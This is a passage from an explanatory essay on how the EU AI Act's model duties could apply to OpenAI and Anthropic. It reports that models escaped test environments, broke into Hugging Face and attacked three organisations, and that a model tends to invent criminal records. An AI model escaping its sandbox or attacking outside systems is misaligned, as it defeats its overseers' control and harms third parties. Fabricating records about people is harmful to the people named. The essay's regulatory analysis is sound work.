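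Those results could reach other companies through the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, downstream providers must receive enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A known tendency to invent criminal records is surely a limitation that matters to a firm building recruitment software. OpenAI could reply that the Act's list of minimum contents does not mention error rates. But the firm could complain to the AI Office, and the Commission could request the error rate without first evaluating the model. Disclosure would not limit the model's output, but it would make it harder for the firm to claim it did not know about the problem.

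### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first case likely to test the Commission's new powers came from company disclosures rather than a complaint. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

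In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would only confirm that it was "currently assessing" the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the investigations open on that timetable, they will begin about half a year after the first disclosure. noyb's complaint about the Norwegian man has been pending for more than three times as long.

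The companies' disclosures supplied the facts, so nobody outside the companies had to prove anything up to this point. A formal complaint would have been difficult because the Commission's public complaints tool excludes model duties. Even Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked, could complain about those duties only if it built an AI system on one of those models.

The cases may still fail because the AI Act may not cover them. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they put them on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during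 internal research.

The Commission has some support in the text, because Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development". The two passages are consistent if the duty applies to the development of a model that the company then sells. On that reading, the Commission has a good case over a test version of a model now on the market, but a poor one over a model that was never released.

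If the Commission finds a breach, it should order the company to test its agents on computers with no internet connection, rather than set a maximum failure rate. Inspectors could check directly that the computers were offline. If the order instead allowed agents to try to break into outside computers in up to 0.1% of test tasks, a company that ran a million tasks could comply despite 1,000 attempts.
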